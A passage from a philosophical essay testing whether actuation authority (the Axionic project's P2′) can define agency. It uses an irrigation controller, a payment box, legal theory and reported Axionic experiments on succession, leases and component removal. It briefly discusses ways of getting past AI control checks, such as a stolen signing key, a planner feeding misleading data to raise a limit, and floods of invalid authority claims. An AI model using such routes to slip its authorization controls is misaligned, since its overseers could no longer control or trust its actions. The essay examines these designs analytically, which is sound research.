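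The method that Juel and colleagues used would place the cause of the approval outside the controller. Suppose the planner is equally likely to send any of eight messages, from 10 to 80 minutes. The controller approves the six that are within its 60-minute limit, so learning that it approved raises the probability of the 40-minute message from 1/8 to 1/6. The simplified formula gives a causal strength of log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits, and attributes all of it to the message. The limit isn't a cause here because it is part of the rule by which the controller responds to messages, and the method counts only states as causes. If the programmer had stored the limit in a memory cell that could also hold the value 30, the setting of 60 would be part of the cause, since 30 would have blocked the message. The two controllers would behave identically as long as nobody changed the cell.

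On Kenton and colleagues' account, the controller is like a thermostat. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would carry on as before, so it isn't an agent by itself. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and the process that created it are together an agent. Likewise, the fixed controller would ignore the wider pipe, but the grower might have set a limit of 30 minutes if she had known about it. The agent is then the controller together with the grower who programmed it. If the water company wrote the rule to increase its sales, the agent includes the company instead of the grower.

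Ohmura and colleagues would not count the controller as an agent either, because it has no law that changes its targets. In their mathematics, a higher level without such a law is epiphenomenal, and the electronics explain everything the controller does. The controller still wouldn't be an agent if the grower changed the limit every week, because the law behind the changes would be in her and not in the controller.

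Abel and colleagues would first ask what frame to use in judging whether the controller is adaptive. It is adaptive if any difference in output counts, since it responds differently to 40 minutes and 70 minutes, but not if only a change in the rule counts, since it always responds the same way to the same message.

For the grower, the fixed limit may be the controller's best feature. If the limit adapted to experience, a planner that supplied misleading harvest data might gradually raise it from 60 minutes to 90. A fixed limit prevents this, but under Kenton and colleagues' definition, the controller is not an agent because it cannot adapt.

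## What "causal right to make the world change" says

The pump-house controller may be too rigid to count as an agent, but valve 3 still needs its signature. Morningstar calls that kind of authority a "causal right to make world change", a phrase that combines two ideas people usually keep separate. "Causal" refers to what produces an effect. An engineer can test whether the valve needs the signature by withholding it and watching the motor. A "right" is ordinarily a status, which someone can have without the power to act on it. The grower still has the right to water her beans during a power cut, even though she can't. Someone can also have the power without the right, as a burglar with the pump-house key does.

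### Hohfeld and the stolen key

The American jurist Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld complained, in two articles of 1913 and 1917, that lawyers used "right" for several different relations. Three of the terms he used to separate them matter here. A liberty, which he called a "privilege", is the absence of a duty, so the grower is at liberty to water at noon if she owes nobody a duty not to. A claim corresponds to someone else's duty, so she has a claim that her neighbour leave the pump alone if he owes it to her to do so. A power is an ability to change people's rights and duties by a voluntary act, such as selling a field or giving a contractor permission to enter it. Owens's *What Is the Problem with Authority* similarly describes commands as a way to change "the normative situation by declaration". When the grower tells a walker "you may cross", she ends the walker's duty to stay out without moving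 the gate.

Someone can have a power without the liberty to use it. Suppose the grower tells her foreman not to sell the old tractor, but local dealers have always bought machinery from him and don't know about the instruction. If he sells it to one of them, the sale will probably bind her, because the law protects buyers who reasonably rely on an agent's apparent authority. The foreman will still have done wrong by selling it.

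Suppose a thief copies the controller's signing key, writes the command 03040, and signs it together with the valve's fresh number. The signature matches, and the water runs for 40 minutes. The thief had a duty to leave the key alone, so the thief had no liberty to do this. The grower may shut the water off without wronging the thief, so the thief had no claim to the water. The thief now owes the grower for the water, but that debt comes from the damage and not from any declaration by the thief, so the thief exercised no legal power. The thief therefore has actuation authority without any of Hohfeld's three rights, because the command worked without the controller rebuilding or authorizing it.

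*AgentEnvelope Authority and Legitimacy* (2026), an individual's draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, defines authority as the ability to produce a valid signature for an action of limited scope. It treats legitimacy as a separate check on whether the action is currently admissible. By these definitions the thief has authority, and only the legitimacy check could stop the water. The draft also gives each permitted action its own 32-byte secret, so a thief who copied the secret for valve 3 could not sign for valve 4.

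### What "right" could add to "causal"

The word "right" might add nothing to the definition. On this *causal reading*, having the causal right just means being the process whose approval the actuation needs. Wu and colleagues use "authority" in a similar way when they deny that it implies legitimacy. On this reading, a controller loses the right if its circuit board burns out, and a thief who copies the key gains as much control over the valve as the controller has.

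On a *system-rule reading*, the right is a status under rules built into the system, like a chess player's right to castle. A player can physically put the king and rook on any squares, but the move counts as castling only if neither piece has moved before and a few other conditions hold. Whether the thief has the right depends on how the rule identifies the right's holder. If the rule lets anyone with a matching signature open the valve, the thief has complied with it. P2′ requires an authorization made inside the controller, so the thief has broken that rule, even though the valve's electronics can't detect the violation.

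On a *social reading*, only people or the law can confer the right. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's problem-space report takes this position on automated systems in general, saying that they generate no authority of their own and can exercise only what a principal grants. It adds that the principal must hold the relevant right or have received it from someone who does. Tokens and credentials represent this authority in machine-readable form but leave out much of the legal and organizational detail. On this reading, the thief has no right, no matter what the electronics accept.

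The system-rule and social readings also disagree even when nobody has stolen anything. If the grower dismisses her engineer but forgets to cancel his credentials, he can install his own controller, which is valid under the system's rules even though she never agreed to it. *Proxy Responsibility* (Garcia-Godinez, 2026) gives the simpler example of a board game in which one player can "authorize" another to buy a country, but neither has any claim to the country when the game ends.

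### Two identical successors

The causal reading fits the test for actuation authority in the companion paper, *Sovereign Actuation Non-Delegability Under Adversarial Pressure*. Later Axionic texts lean towards the system-rule reading. *Authority Beyond Persistence* (McFadzean, 2026) describes authority as something that holds under "the agent's own law", and makes no claim about moral authority or real institutions. *Authority Without Identity*, a post from the same series, calls identity descriptive, because it concerns whether something is the same thing as before, and authority normative, because it concerns what justifies that thing's actions. *Axionic Agency — Interlude VI* (2026) excludes the social reading, since it sets aside legitimacy, fairness and democracy and accepts that a system which perfectly enforces a bad authority is still dangerous.

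The most direct evidence for the system-rule reading comes from a succession experiment in *Authorized Succession Integrity (ASI)* (McFadzean, 2026), which tested whether authority could pass from a system to its replacement without anyone judging how closely the two resembled each other. After a calibration run, a predecessor handed over to a successor. Authority passed at a single moment, when a variable recording who held it changed from "predecessor" to "successor". If the successor's credentials were invalid, the system went into a holding state and activated nobody. In another test, the system revoked the authorization halfway through the handover without needing the successor's cooperation, and the successor never acquired authority.

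The last test used two candidate successors whose internal state and behaviour were bit-for-bit identical. Each had a certificate of provenance, a signed record of where its authorization came from. The certificates differed only in their root signer, the party at the start of the chain of signatures, and the verifier trusted only one of the two signers. The candidate with the trusted signer's certificate took over and ran for five steps. The verifier refused the other before it could act and recorded the untrusted root as the only reason.

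This result rules out the simple view that authority depends only on a system's internals and behaviour. It doesn't show that authority is anything more than causes and effects. If only one of two identical twins has a theatre ticket, the usher will treat them differently because of a piece of card, and will admit the other twin if they swap it. A forged certificate would presumably also pass if the forger had the trusted signer's key, and McFadzean lists the safe custody of provenance among the things that the experiment doesn't establish. The verifier responds to the signature, which is only evidence of the history that is supposed to give the successor its right.

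Still, the handover has the structure of a Hohfeldian power. Whoever can revoke the authorization can change the successor's standing by a deliberate act, and the successor is under what Hohfeld called a "liability", meaning exposure to someone else's power. *Authority Without Identity* requires revocation to be one-sided, because a revocation that needed the successor's agreement would amount to consent rather than sovereignty. In *Succession Receipts*, Sabey proposes a standard format for similar handovers between generations of AI agents. These receipts trace both the authority and the obligations that pass between generations. Another kind of receipt proves that a named human authorized an exact action before it ran. On the social reading, the second kind is closer to what an auditor needs.

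One difficulty remains for the system-rule reading. The "law" in these experiments is a program designed to give effect only to valid claims. *Structural Authority Resistance Under Composition and Pressure* (McFadzean, 2026) reports that authority is either valid under law or has no effect. But if validity and effect always go together, the results cannot show which of them "right" means. One can occur without the other when a thief signs with the controller's key, when somebody wires the motor to a battery, or when an unlimited flood of messages blocks a valid command. The paper's claims do not cover these three cases, although those cases would show whether the word "right" adds anything.

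A further question is what makes the rules binding. The verifier trusts one root signer because somebody configured it to, and Morningstar's note on *Authority Without Identity* raises a possible regress, since whoever revokes authority seems to need authority to do so. For human institutions, *The Nature of Authority*, a book on legal theory, ends the regress with the people who live under the system. Someone who issues an authoritative directive claims a right to issue it, and the claim is plausible because it rests on a system that its subjects acquiesce in. The book also requires that both parties be rationally competent persons and that the directive give the subject a reason to comply. A valve can't acquiesce in a system or have reasons to comply, so on the farm the regress ends with either a setting in the verifier or the grower who chose it. If it ends with the grower, the social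 reading is right about the root, even if the system's rules settle everything below it.

### Authority with an expiry date

The project later introduced temporary grants of authority because its strictest rules had frozen the agents that could change their own kernels. *Kernel Non-Simulability and the Stasis Regime* counted a change as more than cosmetic only if it affected what the agent decided, which changes it would admit, how it verified causes, or how anyone could evaluate it. The project traced all the frozen runs to the same problem. Before making a change, the agent had to show that it could still trace its actions, reject proposals and detect delegation afterwards. Deeper changes affected the machinery it used to show this, so it couldn't certify them. *The Stasis Regime* (2025) stresses that the blocked changes weren't necessarily unsafe. Morningstar's note on the post compares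 the agent to a government that requires an impact assessment for every regulation, including those on impact assessments.

*Authority After Reflection*, which explains the project's next paper, VI.6, responds by giving authority and growth to different parts of the system. A stable kernel keeps the authority and does not improve itself. Successor programs do the improving. They can be as sophisticated and opaque as their designers like, but they have no authority of their own. The kernel grants them "leases", each with a scope, a duration and conditions for revocation. A lease lapses unless the kernel renews it. The kernel checks that each successor stays within its lease, but doesn't need to understand how the successor reasons.

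On the farm, the controller might give a new planner a lease on valves 1 to 3, for at most 60 minutes a night, until 30 September. At midnight on that date the planner loses its right to use those valves, even though nothing inside it changes, because the right is a status under rules. A clock in the controller is enough to enforce this. The waterings in August remain authorized after the lease ends, and the records still show who authorized them.

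A lease, like any other limited grant, is compatible with P2′ only if the controller still rebuilds and signs every command. The lease then works like a Hohfeldian claim. The controller must approve any request within the agreed limits, but the planner can't open a valve without the controller. *Kernel Non-Simulability and the Stasis Regime* suggested limited delegation as one way out of paralysis. The other two were verifying only a sample of changes and accepting general proofs instead of a complete causal chain for each change.

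Leases don't remove the limit that caused the freezing. The kernel may be unable to certify a sufficiently advanced successor even for a week, and it then has to stop granting leases. *Authority After Reflection* calls this point the "competence horizon". It presents the horizon as an improvement because everyone can see where growth has stopped.

### The authorizer as author

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, start from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential American summary of the case law. In the Restatement, agency is a consensual relationship in which one person, the principal, agrees to give another, the agent, the power to affect the principal's legal relations, and keeps a right of control. The agent's power is a power in Hohfeld's sense, held on the principal's behalf. The agent has actual authority when they reasonably believe, from what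 the principal has said or done, that the principal wants them to take the action. An estate agent who still has a client's login after the client says "stop" can therefore submit an offer without actual authority.

Desai and Riedl use agency law as a list of harms to prevent by technical means, and don't recommend applying its rules directly to software. Many of their solutions rely on application programming interfaces, the fixed sets of requests that one program will accept from another. The law influences a human agent through incentives and penalties, but an interface can offer no way to make a forbidden request. This is close to the Axionic preference for blocking violations over punishing them. But they also find that computer scientists have neglected the legal duties of loyalty and of avoiding conflicts of interest. The controller with the water company's 30-minute minimum could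 stay within the limits of every interface on the farm and still be disloyal to the grower.

The philosophical account closest to P2′ is Garcia-Godinez's account of acting by proxy, as when a landlord sells a house through an estate agent. Garcia-Godinez argues that the author of a proxy action is the party who authorized it, not the one who carried it out. P2′ likewise treats the controller that authorizes an action as its author, even if the planner did all the reasoning.

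The resemblance doesn't go much further, because authorization in Garcia-Godinez's sense transfers a normative capacity that the principal must already have. Somebody who doesn't own a house can't authorize an agent to sell it. If I order Brian to kill Scott and he does, I haven't killed Scott by proxy, because I couldn't authorize a killing. The principal is the author only when the proxy stays within the power granted, and both must be agents who intend the authorized action. The pump-house controller has no intentions and no rights over the water to pass on. Even with intentions, it would be the proxy and the grower would be the author. P2′ also ties authorship to authorization, but its authorizer is a component that couldn't authorize anything on Garcia-Godinez's account.

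*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Dias Ferreira, 2026) uses authority to classify artificial agents. An agent is "delegated" if somebody holds a mandate over it, which is an authorization that sets out what it may do for them and that they can revoke. If nobody does, the agent is "autonomous", even if its goals originally came from outside. The paper proposes a theory and reports no experiments, and its author is a researcher at a company called Wyrde AI. It usefully distinguishes a mandate from ownership, a distinction that the phrase "causal right" blurs. The owner keeps the agent running and can shut it down, while the mandate determines what the agent is entitled to do. For example, a supplier might be able to switch off the controller remotely, although only the grower can withdraw the controller's mandate.

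Dias Ferreira also separates the classification from the definition of an agent. Before asking who holds a mandate, he requires a system to have five things: perception, intent, a way of weighing what matters now, constraints, and feedback. The mandate only determines what form an agent takes.

### Accountability and responsibility

The companion paper calls the authorizing component the "accountable author" of an action, meaning only that this component let the action through. If the beans flood because the grower typed 600 into the controller instead of 60, investigators would correctly trace the flood to the controller, but nobody would blame it. Similarly, a faulty brake can be the source of a crash while the blame falls on the mechanic who ignored the fault.

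Accountability among people usually involves more than being the source of something, because accountable people have to explain themselves and may have to apologize or pay. Dias Ferreira assigns this burden to the principal while a mandate is in force and otherwise to the owner. Garcia-Godinez argues that both principal and proxy can be liable for damage caused by a proxy action. An order can also shift responsibility from one person to another, and Owens argues that coercion does the same. None of this changes which component signed the command.

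Courts and tribunals can hold someone liable for an action without finding that they approved it. Desai and Riedl cite a case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its customer-service software promised a passenger a price that the airline didn't want to offer. In the stolen-key example, the log would contain the controller's signature on a watering that the controller never authorized, but legal responsibility would fall on the thief, and perhaps on whoever left the key unprotected.

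Causation still matters to responsibility. Himmelreich (2015), in *Agency as difference-making*, argues that an agent can be responsible for an action only if the right causal relation connects them. He also takes a broad view of who can be an agent, which may include artificial systems. If he is right, a reliable record of which process caused an actuation would help decide who is responsible, but it would not settle whether that process can be responsible at all.

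### A definition that an inspector can apply

An operational definition defines a term by the test used to apply it. Defining authority this way is appealing because two inspectors with opposite views about machine minds can examine the same pump house and reach the same answer. In *Structural Authority Resistance (SIR)* (McFadzean, 2026), a validator classified every claim of authority before the agent began to justify its next action. It rejected claims that were outside their period of validity, revoked, or already used. Even with fifty bad claims for every good one, the good ones still took effect. An auditor could repeat these checks from the records, but no comparable record would show whether the agent had understood a claim or sincerely endorsed it.

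The physicist Percy Bridgman made the general case for definitions of this kind in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927). His model was Einstein's treatment of simultaneity. Einstein asked how anyone would check that two distant events happened at the same time, an idea physicists had assumed they understood. He described a procedure with light signals and showed that observers moving relative to each other would get different answers. Bridgman concluded that a concept means nothing more than the set of operations we use to apply it, a view that became known as operationalism.

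Bridgman accepted the awkward consequence that measuring a field with a tape and measuring it with a surveyor's telescope are different operations and so, strictly speaking, define different concepts of length. Critics objected that a test is not the thing it tests, because if it were, nobody could ever discover that a test was inaccurate.

The stolen key shows the force of this objection. We could test who authorized the watering by checking the log, where the name is the controller's, or by tracing the signal back from the valve, which leads to the thief's laptop. A strict operationalist would have to accept two concepts of authorization, each correctly applied. The grower would say the log is wrong, but she can say that only if authorization is something the log is supposed to record.

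An engineer can reply that a definition only needs to serve its purpose. A "thirty-minute fire door" is one that lasts thirty minutes in a standard furnace test. Real fires differ from the furnace, but builders, insurers and inspectors need one test they can all apply. "Actuation authority" can work the same way if the purpose is to find out whether a planner can get past a controller.

This reply is good as long as people use the term only for that purpose. Passing the furnace test doesn't show that a door will keep out burglars. Similarly, having actuation authority doesn't show that a component is responsible for what happens, remains the same individual over time, or is an agent. Each of those conclusions needs its own argument.

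### A necessary condition or a definition

A necessary condition for agency has to hold for every agent, but a definition also has to exclude everything that isn't an agent. Having four sides, for example, is necessary for being a square but doesn't define one, because many other shapes have four sides.

The Axionic texts mostly state necessary conditions. The companion paper makes one such claim about identity over time, and the note on *Authority Without Delegation* calls non-delegable authority a "necessary precondition" for building accountable systems. The *Axionic Agency Lab* announcement says that agency exists only if certain conditions of coherence hold, and *From Power to Agency* makes the authority kernel one component among several. *Axionic Agency — Interlude VII* (2026) puts authority and agency in different phases of the research programme. It credits the first phase with enforcing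 authority without any use of meaning, and the third with showing that agency plays a causal role. "Causal right to make world change" best describes what the project calls sovereignty, which *Agenthood as a Fixed Point (AFP)* distinguishes from being an agent and describes as "a property of authorization, not intelligence".

Even the claim that agency requires actuation authority needs a qualification. A trainee doctor whose prescriptions all need a consultant's signature has no actuation authority over the treatment, because she can't get a drug to a patient without someone else's authorization. Yet she is plainly an agent when she examines the patient, chooses the drug and writes the prescription. If agency requires actuation authority at all, it can only require authority over at least one thing, such as the movement of her pen.

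## Whether an agent also needs goals and understanding

The trainee doctor is an agent with very little actuation authority. Something that has plenty of authority but doesn't seem to be an agent is a bigger problem for a definition based on authority.

Suppose the grower pays her suppliers through a box in the farm office that holds the only signing key her bank accepts. An accounts program sends the box a proposal, "pay the seed merchant 320 euros". The box copies the message, reads the payee and the amount, and checks that the merchant is one of fifty approved suppliers and the amount is no more than 500 euros. If both checks pass, it builds a new record and signs it, and the bank moves the money. The list and the limit are built into the box's chip, so nobody can change them.

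The payment box passes the test in *Axionic Agency VI.4*. No payment leaves the account without its signature, and no outside item reaches the bank unless the box first rebuilds and authorizes it. If agency is the causal right to change the world, the box is an agent, yet few people would call it one. The pump-house controller raises the same doubt, but less clearly than the payment box, because talk of frost and thirsty beans makes it easy to imagine that the controller cares about the crop.

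A defender of the definition could accept the result and treat "agent" as a technical term, with the box as a minimal example. Such a wide use has precedent, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a very broad sense of "agency" in which anything that changes something else acts on it.

As with the fire door, the drawback is that a pass proves only what the test measures. It wouldn't show that the box has interests or can break a promise. A great many things would also count as agents, including a ticket barrier, which reads a ticket, checks it against fixed rules and sends its own command to its own gate. The Axionic project can't easily take this position, because its FAQ denies that current language models are agents, and it would be odd to grant agency to a ticket barrier but deny it to a system that can plan a week's watering.

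Alternatively, the defender could say that authority is only one of the things an agent needs. This correctly excludes the box, but the definition is incomplete until someone says what the box lacks. Most people would probably say that it doesn't want anything and doesn't understand what it is doing. The project adopted a structural test to avoid such answers. The defender must then either define goals and understanding in a way that an inspector can check, or admit that no inspector can fully check whether something is an agent.

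### Whose goals they are

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) propose three conditions for agency, which they consider individually necessary and jointly sufficient. An agent must define itself as an individual distinct from its surroundings. It must be an active source of its interaction with them ("interactional asymmetry"). It must also regulate this activity by a norm that it can fail to meet ("normativity").

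Being the source of activity is the condition closest to P2′, and it is hard to pin down. It can't mean supplying the energy, because a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work and is still going somewhere. Statistics can't always find the source either. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it go through almost the same motion, apart from a split second at the edge. Barandiaran and colleagues settle on a weaker idea than causation, which they call modulation:

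dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

*S* is the state of the agent, *E* is the state of its surroundings, and *Q* is the set of conditions that govern how each affects the other. The equations for *S* and *E* treat the agent and its surroundings alike. The asymmetry comes from Δp, the agent's change to part of *Q* during some period *T*. The diver's legs change the conditions from standing on rock to falling through air, and gravity causes the rest of the motion.

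This helps the case for authority. On this view, an agent doesn't have to supply the energy, so it presumably doesn't have to supply the reasoning either. By signing, the box changes the conditions under which money can flow from the account to the merchant.

Barandiaran and colleagues use the tremors of Parkinson's disease to show that a movement can start inside a clearly distinct individual, with nobody else causing it, and still not be something the person does. The tremor isn't an action because it isn't governed by any norm of the person's own. The payment box could fail in a similar way if a fault made it build and sign a new payment of 320 euros to the seed merchant every ten minutes. The payee would be on the list, the amount would be within the limit, and each payment would trace to an authorization made inside the box. P2′ would therefore hold even as the repeated payments emptied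 the account.

A kitten whose mother warms it is the reverse case. It has a norm of its own, since it will die if it gets too cold, but its mother is the source of the warming. The beans on the farm are in the same position, because they can do well or badly but somebody else opens the valve.

The box can go wrong, for example by signing for 600 euros, but the limit it breaks is the grower's, and breaking it doesn't harm the box. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't treat a system as a model of agency if it only satisfies norms imposed from outside, such as one that optimizes a function somebody else has fixed. On a strict reading, this excludes the planner as well as the box.

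They trace an agent's own norms to the way it keeps itself going. The agent is a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one other and would run down in isolation, and it adjusts its dealings with its surroundings to help maintain the network. A bacterium that swims towards food meets this standard. If the grower added the electricity company to the box's list, the box's signatures would keep its own power on, but it still wouldn't qualify, because its parts don't keep one another in existence. After a week without power, it would start up again undamaged.

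Barandiaran and colleagues' definition doesn't require metabolism. They allow that habits or patterns of activity in a nervous system might sustain themselves in the same way and generate their own norms. The definition can therefore include a hunger striker, who acts against the body's norms, but this also weakens the condition, since almost any repeated behaviour sustains some habit.

A footnote in *Defining Agency* creates a problem for the Axionic design even if the authorizing component belongs to something that is clearly an agent. It argues that a subsystem that regulates by a fixed norm, regardless of the state of the whole, acts as an external constraint on the agent. An authorizing component with a fixed rule would then lie outside the agent whose actions it authorizes, whereas P2′ puts it at the centre. The argument may exclude too much from the agent. Reflexes also run independently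 of the rest of the organism, and the paper leaves their status open. Someone who has resolved never to lend money to relatives still seems to be following their own rule, although, unlike the box, which can't abandon its limit, they could abandon the rule.

Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, begin from the common view that agency is a special causal power that living things have over themselves. The box lacks this power because it can control a bank account but not itself.

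### Intentions, and goals that predict

Donald Davidson argued that an event is an action only if it is intentional under some description. If someone means to spill their tea and the cup turns out to contain coffee, spilling the coffee is still their action, because it was intentional under the description "spilling what is in the cup". If a neighbour jogs their arm and causes the spill, it is not their action, because they did not intend it under any description.

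The payment can easily be described as something the grower intended, since she installed the box to pay her suppliers, but no description makes it something the box intended.

Davidson also thought that only creatures with language have the attitudes this requires, so infants and dogs would not be agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one way to avoid that result, which is to treat the standard theory as an account of intentional agency and allow simpler kinds of agency beside it. The box could then count as a simpler kind of agent, unless even simple agency requires something like a norm of the agent's own.

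Daniel Dennett's account of goals is much less demanding, because it lets us ascribe beliefs and goals to something whenever doing so predicts its behaviour well. Saying that the box wants to avoid large payments and believes that 600 euros is large correctly predicts a refusal, but "it signs for listed suppliers up to 500 euros" predicts the same refusals and is shorter. Dennett's example of a pointless ascription is saying that a lectern wants to stay exactly where it is, which teaches us nothing new about the lectern. By contrast, hardly anyone could predict a chess program's next move by working through its code, but we can often predict it by assuming that the program wants to win and has noticed the threat to its queen.

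By Dennett's standard, the planner is a better candidate for having goals than the controller or the payment box. An engineer who assumes that the planner wants moist soil will predict that it requests shorter waterings when the grower fits a wider pipe. The adaptation test of Kenton and colleagues also favours the planner, whereas P2′ favours the controller.

Most defenders of the standard theory hold that successful prediction is not enough, and that an agent must really have internal states with the right content. Another worry, a practical one, is that the verdict seems to depend on who is predicting. An engineer who could follow every line of the planner's code would not need to talk about what it wants, although the planner would be the same. Dennett answered this kind of objection by saying that such an observer would miss a real pattern in the behaviour. That seems right about the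 planner, but it gives little support for calling the box an agent, because a single short rule describes the whole pattern of the box's behaviour.

### Reading a payment and understanding it

*Axionic Agency VI.4* bans signing content that the signer can't read. The box complies because it reads one field as a payee and another as an amount, but that doesn't settle whether it understands that it is paying somebody.

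In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with an English rule book. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The rules specify which symbols to send back, based only on the shapes of the symbols received, and the answers read like a native speaker's. The person follows the program without understanding any Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

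Suppose the grower's nephew sits in a room like Searle's and does the box's job by hand. He receives slips written in a code he can't read, compares the shapes with a list, copies some of them onto a form and stamps it. He doesn't know that he is paying a seed merchant. If Searle is right, a chip that does the same thing with voltages understands no more than the nephew does.

The nephew is still an agent. On Davidson's account, the payment is one of his actions because it is intentional under the description "stamping the form". He doesn't understand the payment any more than the box does, so that lack of understanding alone can't show that the box isn't an agent. But he does understand that he is following instructions and could get up and leave, and the box has nothing comparable.

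Functionalists reject Searle's conclusion. They hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role among inputs, outputs and other mental states, so anything with the right organization can understand, regardless of what it is made of. Some reply that the person is only one part of the system and that the whole room understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorize the rule book, do all the work in their head and still not understand. Others reply that symbols acquire meaning when cameras and motors connect them to the world, to which Searle answered that a camera only delivers more symbols.

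Even if functionalists are right that some machine could understand a payment, the payment box doesn't by their standard, because the number 320 has almost no role inside it. The box only compares the number with 500 and copies it into a record. For the grower, 320 euros is also more than last year's seed bill, less than the tractor repair, and a worry if the harvest is late.

Ned Block's "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981) describes an imaginary machine that stores every sensible conversation of up to an hour. Each time the tester types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the one so far and prints the next line. It would converse as well as a person, although its programmers did all the thinking. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself. Functionalists can accept this,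 because a table of stored answers lacks the internal organization they think intelligence requires. One objection is that nobody could build the machine. If each turn had only ten sensible continuations, a hundred turns would produce 10¹⁰⁰ conversations, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

A table is practical for payments. With fifty suppliers and every amount up to 500 euros, in whole cents, there are 2.5 million permitted payments. An engineer could store a finished record for each one and have the box look up the record that fits the message. This box would accept and refuse the same proposals as the box that reads and compares. It would also sign only records from its own memory, so nothing from outside would reach the bank unchanged. It's debatable whether looking up a record counts as rebuilding it, but neither design has the threat that P2′ addresses. P2′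 therefore can't be used to tell whether a component understands anything, and it was never intended for that.

The project's defence is that accountability doesn't require understanding. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, a University of Michigan working paper updated in July 2026, Chai and Railton (2025) point out that the law can fine a company or break it up without supposing that it has a unified mind. But they also say that, in place of a mind, a company must be able to pursue goals, cooperate with others, follow or violate norms, and benefit or suffer from what happens to it. The law can't fine the payment box as it can a company, so the comparison supports the defence only in part.

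### From authority to reasons

In January 2026 the project gave its own answer to what something like the box lacks. *Axionic Agency — Interlude V* distinguishes agency from sovereignty, which is authority that nothing can bypass. It proposes that the minimal addition needed to turn a sovereign system into an agent is that its actions depend causally on its reasons.

A reason in this sense has to remove a real option. Suppose a more elaborate payment box must write a justification before it acts, and it writes "the last delivery was short, so I may not pay the full bill". A compiler turns this into a constraint that prevents the box from paying in full. The justification counts as a reason even if the delivery was complete, because the compiler checks its form and not its truth. An explanation written after the box had paid would not count, because it would not remove any option.

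This is closer to the standard theory of action than the project's vocabulary suggests. The project's first agent of this kind drew its justifications from fixed lists of beliefs and preferences. The compiler determines what counts as causing an action "in the right way", and it also excludes flukes, because a choice that doesn't pass through it never becomes an action. The project adds a test of whether the behaviour changes when the reasons are removed.

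In the trial of that first agent, McFadzean offered it ten actions, some of which earned high rewards but violated its preferences. Over 50 steps, an unconstrained comparison system earned a reward of 500 and had a violation rate of 100%. The agent earned 414, and McFadzean calls the missing 86 points the "Agency Tax". When he scrambled the agent's justifications, it halted after one step. When he bypassed the compiler, it earned 500 and violated its preferences as often as the comparison system did. The justifications affected what the agent did, but its violation rate was still 76% with both the justifications and the compiler intact.

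The nephew in the coded room probably wouldn't meet this standard. He has reasons for what he does, but he doesn't write them down in a fixed format before stamping each form.

### What happened when the parts came out

In *VIII.6 — Necessary Conditions for Non-Reducible Agency*, McFadzean (2026) applied the removal test to a later version of the same system. "Non-reducible" means no fixed policy or simulator could produce the same behaviour. Each experiment removed one part, prevented the rest of the system from compensating, and made the system try to continue. Crashes counted as technical failures, not as evidence.

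The program had a store for new commitments but never wrote to it, so removing the store would have changed nothing. McFadzean first connected the store, so that the system saved each successful justification as a precedent and read it at the next step, and then cut the connection. The precedents always filled a window of exactly 512 tokens (short chunks of text), so the system could not carry information forward through the length of its prompt.

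The table combines the methods of VIII.6 with the explanation in *The Load-Bearing Parts of Agency*, the project's plain-language post about it.

| Part | How the experiment removed it | What the post says is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Justification traces, which record how a constraint follows from reasons | Deleted the traces and kept the constraints' labels | Rules still run, but no reasons connect them to choices |
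| Meaning during deliberation | Replaced the names of objects with code names, then decoded the output | The system can't tell a serious conflict from a trivial one |
| Reflection, the ability to revise commitments | Blocked all changes to the store | Behaviour becomes a fixed policy |
| Persistence of commitments | Reset the store between episodes | Behaviour breaks up into unconnected episodes |

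Each removal led to "ontological collapse" in all five of its runs, each with a different random seed. McFadzean defines this collapse as the loss of "authored constraint-following" and concludes that all four parts are necessary for non-reducible agency in this architecture.

Much of this follows from the project's definitions, before any run begins. The project calls a constraint "authored" if it comes from the system's own reasons, and the traces are the record of that. Deleting the traces therefore leaves the remaining constraints unauthored by definition. A system that can't revise its commitments has a fixed policy, and the project's list of failures already counts behaviour equivalent to a static policy as reducible. The archive's notes on VIII.6 give no numerical threshold for collapse that would make the verdict independent of these definitions.

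The project's texts also disagree about what it would have meant if the system had survived losing one of the four parts. Interlude V allows that a part could turn out to be decorative, so that removing it changes the system's explanations but not its actions. *From Power to Agency* says that agency which survives the removal of a part was never real. Under that rule, no experiment could count against the four parts, because if the system collapses without one, the part counts as necessary, and if the system carries on, it counts as never having been an agent.

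A follow-up eight days later, *VIII.7 — Minimal Viable Reflective Sovereign Agency (MVRSA)* (McFadzean, 2026), was better in this respect. It defined collapse as success on no more than 10% of tasks, or an immediate halt. The agent moved around a grid of 25 squares, collecting, stamping and delivering items under rules that sometimes contradicted one another. With every part in place, it always succeeded. Success fell to 0% without traces or access to the rules' meaning, to between 5% and 10% without reflection, and to about 10% without persistence.

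These numbers measure something other than the word "agent", but they don't show that the missing parts are parts of agency. The agent's program requires it to cite a trace for every repair to its rules, so it is bound to get stuck when the traces are gone. An agent that has to deliver items would presumably also score 0% if its "deposit" action were removed, and nobody thinks that action is essential to agency. VIII.7 states its principle as "if removing component X does not cause collapse, X was never constitutive". That is reasonable, but it doesn't follow that X is constitutive whenever removing it does cause collapse, because the collapse may show only that the task needs X.

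The experiment on meaning replaced each rule's conditions and effects with arbitrary labels, but the agent still received information about which rule had fired and when. The agent succeeded in all 100 runs with readable rules and in none with the labels. With the labels, it still carried out every action it chose, but it never detected that its rules conflicted. Suppose one rule says that valve 3 must be open at two o'clock and another says that it must be shut. If the agent sees only EFFECT_1 and EFFECT_2, it cannot tell that the two exclude each other.

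*Minimal Viable Reflective Sovereign Agency* (2026), a post about the result, describes this as a loss of "normative competence" (the ability to understand and repair the rules that define a task) but not of "execution competence" (the ability to do the task). The payment box has some execution competence but no normative competence. The post doesn't deny that a system with unlimited training could work out rules from feedback, and it doesn't claim that people inspect their own rules in this way.

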